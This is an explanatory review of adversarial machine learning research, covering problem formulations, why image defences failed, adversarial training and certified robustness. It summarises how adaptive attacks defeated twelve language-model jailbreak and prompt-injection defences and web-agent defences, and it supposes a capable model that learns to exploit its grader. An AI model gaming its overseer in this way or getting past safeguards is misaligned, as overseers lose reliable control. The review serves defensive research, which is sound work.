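# Choosing problem formulations that allow partial progress in AI robustness and alignment

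## What is a problem formulation, and what counts as a partial win?

Adversarial machine learning studies how people can deliberately make machine learning systems fail, and how to build systems that withstand these attempts. Its best-known finding, from about 2013, is that an imperceptible change to a photograph can make an accurate image classifier give an absurd answer. AI alignment, a neighbouring field, works on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Both fields face the problem that a system can behave well in ordinary use and still fail badly on a single input that someone has deliberately searched for.

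Work in AI robustness or alignment starts from a problem formulation, a statement of what the attacker may do, what the defender must achieve, and how to score success. Researchers have spent a decade on some formulations with little progress, while others, some closely related to these, have produced modest results that lasted.

### Carlini's warning

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* at the 2024 Vienna Alignment Workshop, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph that a classifier had correctly labelled a tabby cat, with 88% confidence. After a change that people could barely see, the same classifier labelled it guacamole, with 99% confidence. Carlini granted that this threatens nobody. But he said that any five-year-old can solve the problem, and that his field had written about nine thousand papers on it in ten years and made very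 little headway.

He drew his evidence from the best work. By 2020, the record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, had been climbing in roughly a straight line. At that rate it would have reached about 90% by 2024. Instead it leveled off, despite many attempts to raise it. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models, published between 2018 and 2024, on the public leaderboard for that one task.

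Carlini advised avoiding any problem that is a "strict superset of the adversarial example problem", meaning one that nobody could solve without also solving adversarial examples. Suppose an alignment proposal has one AI model grade the work of a second, more capable one. If the second model learns to produce whatever gets high grades, the grader has to be right even on outputs that exploit its weaknesses, which is the adversarial example problem with an AI as the attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, had already rated popular alignment agendas by how easily the main system could exploit its helper and how much incentive it would have to do so. It rated scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, worse than imitation learning, in which a model copies demonstrations. It found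 some risk in every agenda, though FAR.AI itself calls the ratings subjective.

Carlini told his audience that there were lots of ways to choose a problem outside the trap, but he didn't name any. He guessed that his own field had perhaps made its problem too hard by giving the attacker full access to the model and freedom to change the pixels. A later paper he co-wrote, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), gives slightly more guidance. It recommends that researchers who want scientific understanding pick formal, well-defined sub-problems, where they can at least measure progress. It acknowledges that even these may remain unsolved, as the problem of small changes to images has.

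### The parts of a formulation

The threat model is the part of a formulation that describes the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the official taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks in much the same way. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence without a threat model is often not a scientific claim, because either no experiment could contradict it or a trivial one would.

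The attacker's goal depends on the system. With an image classifier, the goal is a mistake, and an input altered on purpose to cause one is called an adversarial example. Sometimes any wrong label will do, but a malware author cares only about getting a malicious program labelled harmless. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of attack by the user's role. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim of someone else, who hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against the user. An attacker who can tamper with training can also plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a secret trigger is present.

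A problem formulation also specifies what the attacker may do. Research on images usually limits the attacker to a perturbation radius, the largest change allowed under some measure of distance. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that few real attackers face such a limit, and set out a range of looser ones. For example, someone pirating a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the stream past an automatic copyright filter, but can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because the viewers also want the stream to get through. Jailbreaks have no natural radius. Any text is allowed because, as Rando and colleagues point out, harmful help is harmful whatever the user typed to get it. They contrast this with image attacks, where turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog would be cheating because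 the right answer changes too.

The last parts of the threat model are what the attacker knows and how many attempts they get. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters and the defence, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, possibly a limited number of times. Security researchers tend to be pessimistic about what the attacker knows. Kerckhoffs' principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and to keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. Nasr and colleagues are also pessimistic about the attacker's computing power, and consider a defence insecure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

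Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender gains a large advantage if the attacker has to go first. An attack method that ignores the defender's model is a fixed source of unusual inputs, so the defender can collect samples from it and train on them. If the defender goes first, the attacker can study the defence and design an attack specifically for it, called an adaptive attack. Most image research nominally has the defender go first. A company running an online service can patch it after each attack, so the two sides take turns.

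A formulation must also specify whether the defender may abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person or a safer system. Many defences that abstain rely on a detector, which flags inputs or outputs as attacks.

A problem formulation also sets how many failures the defender can tolerate. Average-case performance is how often a system works on the inputs it normally receives, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the most damaging input the rules allow. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an adversary searching for it may find it quickly. Carlini and colleagues therefore value attacks even when nobody malicious is present, because if a determined attacker cannot cause a failure, bad luck probably won't either.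 Rando and colleagues think that developers of language models may well be making progress on the average case but have barely improved the worst case.

The last part of a problem formulation is the method of checking results. This is easy for a photograph, because the label is either right or wrong. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether an answer was harmful, and researchers usually use another language model to do this. Rando and colleagues list some of the ways this goes wrong. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can also get a near-perfect score without stopping the attacks the judge misses. In the questions after his talk, Carlini said that he could tell within two days whether a defence for image classifiers worked, but doubted that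 anyone in the world knew how to do the same for a language model.

Changing any of these parts changes what a score means. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through robots and other machines, warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models, because a planted backdoor that works and a sticker that only degrades a robot's performance are different risks.

### Bounding the damage from both sides

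The worst case has an exact definition. Write f for the classifier, x for an image with true label y, d for the measure of distance and ε for the perturbation radius. The worst-case error rate is

R(ε) = average over (x, y) of [ maximum, over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

The term 1{f(x′) ≠ y} equals 1 when the classifier mislabels x′ and 0 otherwise. The bracket is therefore 1 if any permitted alteration fools the classifier, and the average is the share of images on which a perfect attacker would succeed. When ε = 0, the formula gives the ordinary error rate on a test set. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat a smoother version of the formula as a contest in which the attacker solves the inner maximum and the defender adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the result.

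For a large network, the maximum is usually too hard to compute, so researchers bound it from below and above. Attacks give the lower bound. An attack that finds a bad x′ proves that the bracket is 1 for that image, but a failed attack proves nothing because a better one might succeed. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the true damage and the damage the attack finds. They warn that a defence can score well by widening this gap without removing the adversarial examples.

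A certificate gives an upper bound by proving that no change within a given radius alters the model's answer on a given input. If that answer is also correct, the bracket is 0 and will stay 0. Suppose the best attack fools the classifier on 300 of 1,000 test images, and certificates cover 450 that it labels correctly. The true worst-case error rate on those 1,000 images is then between 30% and 55%. A stronger attack can raise the lower bound and a sharper proof can reduce the upper bound, but neither can invalidate the other's bound.

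### The test for a partial win

A partial win is a result that falls short of full security but keeps a stated value after attackers have studied the defence and adapted to it. A defence in an arms race does not qualify, because it loses its value when the next attack appears, and then somebody has to build a new defence. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences for language models. For most of these, the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, but attacks tailored to the defences got past most of the 12 in more than 90% of test cases.

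In one set of experiments, Uesato and colleagues tested published defences against stronger attacks. One defence, which cleaned up images before classifying them, fell from 75% accuracy in its original evaluation to zero. Adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues in which the model learns from attacked images, had shown 47% accuracy on a different image collection, and the stronger attacks did not lower that figure. Only the 47% result was a partial win, even though the 75% result had looked better when it was published.

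The defender has to state the value beforehand, together with the threat model it belongs to. Carlini and colleagues hold attackers to that threat model too. If a defender claims robustness to changes up to a certain size under one measure of distance, an attacker who uses a different measure may show that the claim is of little practical use, but has not broken the defence. The value also has to be worth achieving, since a chatbot that refuses every request is immune to jailbreaks but useless.

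Without a proof, a result that has survived every attack so far could still be broken. A result that has withstood several years of competent attack deserves more trust than one that has withstood a month, and a result that nobody has seriously attacked is untested.

### One classifier, four formulations

One example is a CIFAR-10 classifier facing a white-box attacker with the usual radius of 8/255, which lets the attacker shift each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

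Suppose the classifier must be correct on every nearby image. It succeeds on a photograph of a cat if it answers "cat" for the original and every permitted alteration, and its score is the share of test photographs on which it succeeds. Nobody can try every alteration, so the public leaderboard reports accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. A better attack could lower every score on the leaderboard. Full success would mean accuracy under attack about as high as accuracy without it. A partial win would be lower accuracy under attack that new attacks fail to reduce further.

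Another formulation uses a smaller radius and requires a proof. A photograph counts only if the classifier labels it correctly and the defender can prove that no change within that radius alters the label. A defender who does this for half the test photographs has a partial win that no later attack can overturn, provided the proofs are sound. However, Carlini and colleagues judged in 2019 that the best unproved defences often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than anything researchers could certify. They also stressed that the proofs cover only the photographs tested, not new ones.

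Allowing the classifier to abstain again changes what counts as success. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) requires the classifier to label the untouched photograph correctly and, for every altered version within the radius, either label it correctly or reject it. Without the requirement on untouched photographs, a classifier that rejected everything would get a perfect score. A practical score would also have to report how many ordinary but blurry or noisy photographs the classifier rejects, since the users who send them are not attacking it.

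Limiting the attacker to ten tries requires another change to the threat model. The limit matters only against a black-box attacker, because a white-box attacker can practise a million times on a private copy and then use a single try. Even a black-box attacker can practise on a substitute network, since adversarial examples built for one network often fool another. Success under this limit is a matter of probability. If each try has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker with ten tries succeeds about 9.6% of the time, and one with a thousand tries almost always does. A defender could truthfully claim to stop nine in ten attackers limited to ten tries without having removed any adversarial examples from the model. According to *Physical AI*, that figure should not be put in a table next to the leaderboard's.

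## Why were so many defences broken once attackers adapted to them?

Most research on adversarial examples has tried to build a classifier that correctly labels every image within a small radius of the original, even when the attacker has white-box access. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported fooling every network they studied on every image they tried.

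Changes chosen to mislead a network reduce its accuracy far more than random noise does. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the network still labelled about half the digits correctly. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large brought its accuracy to zero. Many of the images altered this way also fooled networks with a different design or trained on a separate set of images, so the weakness wasn't an accident of one training run.

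Szegedy and colleagues also mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small digit classifier, and its error on ordinary digits fell from about 1.6% to below 1.2%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a simple, fast way to produce the examples and used them for training too. This kind of training developed into the one defence that lasted, but researchers proposed many others over the next few years.

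### Nine defences at one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine learning conferences, that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without offering a proof. They excluded two defences that came with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. They evaluated each defence under the threat model its developers had chosen.

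Athalye and colleagues broke six of the nine defences completely and a seventh partly. The other two were both versions of adversarial training, and their accuracy could not be reduced below what the developers had claimed.

Some defences lost most or all of their accuracy. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value in an image with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at roughly the usual radius, and the new attack reduced this to zero. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up an image before classifying it, fell from 46% accuracy to 9%. Another defence randomly resizes and pads each photograph. Its developers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind and reduced accuracy to 0%.

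The original tests had misled people because of how attacks on image classifiers work. An attacker normally follows the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel and how much that change will increase the model's error. Developers also use gradients to train the model. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini stated the connection as a rule: "If you can train your model, you can attack your model."

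Seven of the nine defences spoiled the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding converts colour values into discrete steps, so a slight change of colour has either no effect or a sudden one, and the gradient no longer gives a useful direction. Randomized defences produce a different gradient each time. Defences that pass the image through a very long chain of computations can make the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. In all these cases a standard attack gets stuck, so the defence looks strong. But an attacker who knows what is spoiling the gradient can estimate it another way and find the adversarial examples.

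Developers could sometimes have noticed from their own results that their attacks were too weak. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training, for example, had 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples generated on a different network. A white-box attacker knows more about the model and should never do worse, so the attack must have been failing for some reason other than the model's robustness. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy from 80% to 30%.

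Other published figures were impossibly high. Mądry and colleagues pointed to a paper that reported 70% accuracy when the attacker could shift each colour value by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifts of just over 0.5 are enough to turn any picture into the same plain grey, which nobody can classify.

### Thirteen more, after better testing

The obvious remedy was for developers to run adaptive attacks on their own defences. Almost none did so in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

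Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know whether the better testing had produced better defences. They picked 13 defences from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on every one they picked. Their attacks got past all 13. When contacted, the developers of 12 defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other didn't reply.

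The CIFAR-10 results for six of the defences show how much the figures changed once attackers adapted. The ensemble diversity figures are for a smaller perturbation radius than the others.

| Defence | Idea | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Many networks, each trained on a different yes-or-no task | 57% | under 5% |
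| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Only the strongest signals in each layer pass to the next | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | Several networks trained to differ from one another | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | Blends the image with others before classifying it | about 57% | 43.9% |
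| Asymmetrical adversarial training | One adversarially trained detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

Three of the six ended near zero. Mixup inference ended at about the accuracy that the same network had without it, 42.5%.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences, and they called the fault in the original evaluations "methodological rather than technical". The developers of the ensemble diversity defence had stopped some of their attacks after ten steps. Running the same type of attack for longer and with better settings was alone enough to cut accuracy from 48% to 10%. Many developers had also reused adaptive attacks built for earlier defences without considering what it would take to defeat their own.

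Some of the mistakes were subtler. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive, because its developers "seemed to have done everything right". The developers had designed an attack specifically for their defence, but its objective was slightly wrong, so it wasted some of the permitted change to the input. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack.

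The pattern continued into 2024. Carlini told the Vienna workshop about a defence published that year at a leading computer security conference. The classifier had 92% accuracy on ordinary images. When he ran the developers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%, even though an attack should lower it. Carlini changed one character of the attack code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

In a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compared his field with cryptography. Cryptographers took less than six years to reach AES, a standard cipher that he called "basically perfect". His own field had been working for longer and was still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. He did think researchers had become very good at evaluating defences, if they tried hard.

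### Adversarial training, the exception

Adversarial training is the main defence on this record that kept its value. Mądry and colleagues' version of the worst-case formula replaces the 0-or-1 error with a loss L, a smooth measure of how wrong the network's answer is, and has the defender minimize the result:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum, over all δ within the radius ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

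Here θ stands for the network's parameters and δ for the attacker's change to the image.

The developer alternates between attacking the network and training it. For each training image, a short search (seven steps on CIFAR-10) finds a change within the allowed radius that raises the loss. The developer then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image. Danskin's theorem shows that this adjustment reduces the worst-case loss if the function is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for a neural network, but the loss still fell steadily.

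The method depends on the quality of this inner search. Mądry and colleagues checked it by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around the same image. The searches ended in different places but with very similar losses, and none found a much higher loss than the rest. They took this as evidence that a network trained against this search would also resist other attacks that rely on gradients. Networks trained on a weaker, one-step attack at the usual radius learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to a multi-step one.

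Size mattered too. Small networks trained against the strong attack learned nothing useful and gave the same answer for every image.

Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly, and 45.8% under the strongest attack at radius 8/255. On handwritten digits, an easier task, they reached 89.3% under attack with a much larger radius. They called the CIFAR-10 figure "still far from satisfactory", but also wrote that secure neural networks were within reach, and invited other researchers to attack their models.

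Other researchers have now had more than eight years to attack the CIFAR-10 model. RobustBench, the public leaderboard, lists its accuracy under attack as 44.04%, less than two percentage points below the original figure. This is the clearest partial success in the field's first decade, even though the model still fails on more than half of the images.

Later researchers improved on it, mostly with larger networks and more training data. RobustBench lists 59.53% for a paper from 2019, 65.87% for one from October 2020, 71.07% for one from 2023 and 73.71% for one from 2024. The score rose by about 22 points in the roughly three years to October 2020, and by 8 in the next four. The 2024 model still led the leaderboard in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks it first.

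Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained that model for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They used 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. With the usual ten steps, the inner search also makes each round of training take about nine times as much compute as ordinary training.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* finds that the robust CIFAR-10 models label between 82% and 94% of unaltered images correctly, while its undefended reference model gets 99.44%. Differences in network design explain part of this gap, but a substantial gap remains when the designs match.

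Adding components to adversarial training has often made it less effective. Adversarial training alone scored more than 40% under attack, but only 30% with thermometer encoding and 32% with ME-Net. The added component degrades the gradient during training, so the network trains against a weak attack and remains vulnerable to a strong one. A more recent example from the RobustBench leaderboard is MeanSparse, a component that its developers added to the 2024 record model. Under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard attack, the combination scored 75.28%, which would have been a new record. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's score.

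### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of defences for language models could have learned from this history, but Nasr and colleagues judged in October 2025 that these defences were tested less well than image defences had been ten years earlier. Many developers ran a fixed list of known jailbreaks or prompt injections and counted how many succeeded. Others used a general-purpose automated attack with little computing power and did not adapt it to the defence. Several had also trained their defence on examples of known attacks, so a low attack success rate on similar examples was weak evidence that the defence would stop a new attack.

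Nasr and colleagues chose their 12 defences to cover a wide range of techniques. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work from four kinds: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

Some of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents, standard prompt injections succeeded against these defences as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

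Training the model on known attacks did no better. Meta SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. They also defeated Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, on every harmful request in the test.

PIGuard, a filter that looks for prompt injections, had the lowest attack success rate of the 12 defences, at 71%. Three other filters let through more than 90% of attacks. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time without the user's real request, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time. These rates come from different tests, so they don't give a reliable ranking of the defences.

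The human participants collectively beat the defence in every scenario that Nasr and colleagues gave them, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of those scenarios. With image classifiers, by contrast, simple programs are far better than people at finding adversarial examples.

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found much the same with AI agents that browse the web. They built 360 test pages with misleading pop-ups and let an automated attacker revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds. The attacker knew how the defence worked but had no access to its parameters. An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed a harmful action, such as downloading a malicious file, before the defence raised an alarm. The average success rate was 91.87% across ten defences for agents that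 see only screenshots, and 91.99% across 11 defences for agents that also get a list of the page's buttons and links. One defence may have done much better than the rest, but the averages are too high for several to have done so. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight prompt injection defences tested.

### Careless testing, an unfair problem or deficient models

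Careless testing accounts for most of the gap between the accuracy developers claimed and the accuracy attackers later measured. It may also have slowed progress, since researchers who believe a false result will build on it. But it can't explain why the reliable figures are so low. One of the two ICLR defences that survived in 2018, a variant of adversarial training, had been tested properly from the start. Its developers reported only 16% accuracy at half the usual radius, which was about right. If everyone had tested this well, far fewer broken defences would have been published, but the best classifier's accuracy would probably still be about 74%.

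The formulation may have been too demanding. Bartoldson and colleagues found direct evidence for this when they showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best model. In some cases people also rejected the original label, for example because the attack had changed a horse so much that it no longer looked like one. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label, so people would score only about 90% on the benchmark. A few developers had claimed more robustness than people could achieve. One defence for handwritten digits supposedly kept 75% accuracy after an attacker had altered 55 pixels, although altering 25 is enough to change which digit people see.

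Images with the wrong label account for only about 10 of the roughly 26 points separating the best model from a perfect score. The model loses the other 16 or so points on images that people still get right. This split is approximate because it comes from a small study.

Carlini suspected that white-box access made the problem too hard. Mądry and colleagues' results partly support this. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 45.8% against an attacker with full access, and 64.2% against one who had to develop attacks on a separately trained copy. However, the attackers in Zhang and colleagues' study had no access to any parameters and still succeeded more than nine times in ten. They could write almost anything in the pop-up, while an image attacker must keep changes to the image within a small radius. Hiding the model therefore helps, but apparently not enough to make up for a wide choice of inputs.

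The remaining explanation is that the models lack something basic that people have. In an early attempt to identify it, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they respond to their inputs in a largely linear way, which lets many tiny changes add up to a large effect. Thermometer encoding was an attempt to break this linearity, but it gave no measurable protection. The theory could still be right, because the encoding may have left the rest of the network as linear as before, but nobody has turned the theory into a working defence.

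The strongest evidence that something is missing is how much computation current methods would need to match people. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of data, and fitted a formula that predicts robustness from these quantities. The formula predicts that matching people on CIFAR-10 with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited training images. 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024 would need around 3,000 years to do this. Their record model used a little over 10^21 operations. Mądry and colleagues were right that larger networks would help, but scale alone can't practically close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the field needs better training algorithms and network designs, as well as attacks that produce only images that still fit their labels.

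Language models have no equivalent of adversarial training that works nearly as well as it does for image classifiers, probably because the inner search for the worst-case input is harder for text. For an image, ten steps are enough to find a change close to the worst one. For text, a widely used automated attack needs about 256,000 queries to the model to produce one short string, and Nasr and colleagues still consider attacks of this type unreliable. Developers can't train against the worst case without a quick way to find it. Most have trained on stored attacks instead, which fails for the same reason that one-step training failed on images. The detector in Data Sentinel, one of the 12 defences, was trained against an attacker who adapts during training, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case.

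## What have guarantees against small perturbations achieved?

Mądry and colleagues' network has kept almost all of its measured accuracy since 2017, but a better attack could still lower it. A certificate rules this out because its proof covers every input within the radius.

A certificate can still be wrong if the program that computes it has a bug. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point to a precedent in differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics with a proven limit on what they reveal about any one person. Researchers in that field developed attacks that exploit how computers round numbers. Programmers can fix such a bug, and the theorem behind the certificate stays true.

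It is hard to prove anything about a network large enough to be useful. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reviewed the methods available at the time. Exact methods, which determine whether an adversarial example exists, had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). Methods that needed less computation proved robustness only within a smaller radius than the true one, and they also didn't work on networks good enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

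### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoid analysing the network at all. They use it to build a new, "smoothed" classifier, which answers with the label that the network gives most often when it sees the image under random noise. Other researchers had already proposed this, but had proved smaller radii than the method deserved. The procedure for certifying one image is:

1. Add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and ask the network for a label. Do this for 100 noisy copies and take the most common label, say "cat", as the candidate.
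2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the network labels "cat".
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of "cat", cautious enough to be wrong at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p is above one half, certify "cat" within the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, gives the z for a given probability. The radius is measured in the ℓ2 norm, or straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. Colour values run from 0 to 1.

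If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64. If p is 0.99, R is about 1.16. The number of copies matters because p is a lower bound estimated from them. When 99 out of 100 copies are classified as "cat", p is only about 0.91 and R is 0.67. When 99,000 out of 100,000 are, R is just under 1.15. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, R can't exceed about 1.9, because a sample of that size can't rule out rare disagreements.

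To see why the formula holds, picture the noisy copies as a cloud of points centred on the image. A share p of the cloud lies in the region where the network answers "cat". An attacker who alters the image shifts the whole cloud, and succeeds only if "cat" loses its majority. Nobody knows the shape of the "cat" region, so Cohen and colleagues assume the worst shape that is consistent with p. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, shows that the worst shape has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. If p is 0.9, this boundary must lie 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5. Any shorter shift leaves the centre on the "cat" side, and more than half of the cloud with it. In general, a shift of length s leaves "cat" with at least this share of the cloud:

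Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ )

The share is above one half exactly when s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

This proof uses no fact about the network except p, so it works for a network of any size or design. No proof from p alone could cover shifts longer than R, because for any such shift, some classifier with the same p would change its answer.

The certified changes are very small. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 colour values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each one by about a third of a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An attacker can also concentrate the change. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of length 1 can alter one pixel by 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

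At σ = 0.5, the noise on such an image has a typical length of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius certified at p = 0.9. The radius is so much smaller because the noise is spread over every direction, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 along each, while the attacker puts the whole change into one direction.

### Certificates without chance

Certificates from randomized smoothing have a small chance of being false. Deterministic methods avoid this risk, but they have to track how the attacker's perturbation propagates through the network.

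One family of methods, interval bound propagation, replaces each colour value in an image with the range of values that the attacker could give it, then calculates the range of possible results at each layer in turn. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses a version that certifies an image only if the true class provably scores higher than every other class. The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, because the calculation allows for combinations of extreme values that no single image could produce. Developers therefore have to train the network to keep the ranges narrow, which restricts what it can learn.

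Another family of methods limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. Suppose a network separates cats from dogs with a single score, positive for cats and negative for dogs. If the constant is at most K and the score is 0.8, no input change smaller than 0.8/K can bring the score down to zero. The simplest way to calculate K for a deep network is to multiply the constants of all its layers. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each would give a K of about a million, so the guarantee would cover only uselessly small changes.

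*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building every layer so that its constant is at most 1. It uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and keeps them orthogonal throughout training. Its largest network, with 2 billion parameters, has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at a radius of 1 on ImageNet, which is the share of test images it labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. The earlier Lipschitz network used for comparison reached 14.2%. Certified accuracy was still rising with size. On a subset of ImageNet with 400 classes, it rose from 22.9% to 30.0% when the network had about 16 times as many parameters.

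### Certified accuracy since 2019

The first smoothed ImageNet classifier, PixelDP, had a certified accuracy of 16% at radius 0.5. Cohen and colleagues reached 49%, partly because their sharper theorem gives a larger radius for the same votes on noisy copies of an image. Better analysis can raise certified accuracy, whereas accuracy measured by running attacks tends to fall as the attacks improve. By early 2022, other researchers had reached a certified accuracy of 57% with improved training.

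The next large gain came from work on image generation. A smoothed classifier has to recognise images under heavy noise, and diffusion models learn to generate images by removing noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a publicly available diffusion model to remove the noise before passing images to a publicly available classifier, and trained neither model. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%. They say the method needed no new technical ideas, and it takes fewer than 15 lines of code.

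They also studied why it worked. Generating a picture usually takes many small denoising steps, but here repeated steps made the diffusion model add details that weren't in the original. A single step gave a blurrier picture that the classifier recognised more often. Training the diffusion model on a range of noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, the classifier was right 72.3% of the time after a standard diffusion model had cleaned them, and 60.1% after cleaning by a model trained only on that noise level.

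Later work mostly tried to reduce the computation this takes or to fix its weaknesses. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trained one network to both denoise and classify. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the denoiser misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the classifier on the most damaging of these errors, and report higher certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

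*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained network that turns each image into a point in an abstract space, where each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cluster. A simple formula gives the radius within which a point stays with its cluster. The paper's CIFAR-10 results are the highest in the table below, but its guarantee assumes a limit on how fast the pretrained network's output changes near each image. Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the network.

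All figures in the table are certified accuracy in the ℓ2 norm, and a dash means no figure for that radius.

| Source | Test images | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet | – | 49% | 37% | 19% |
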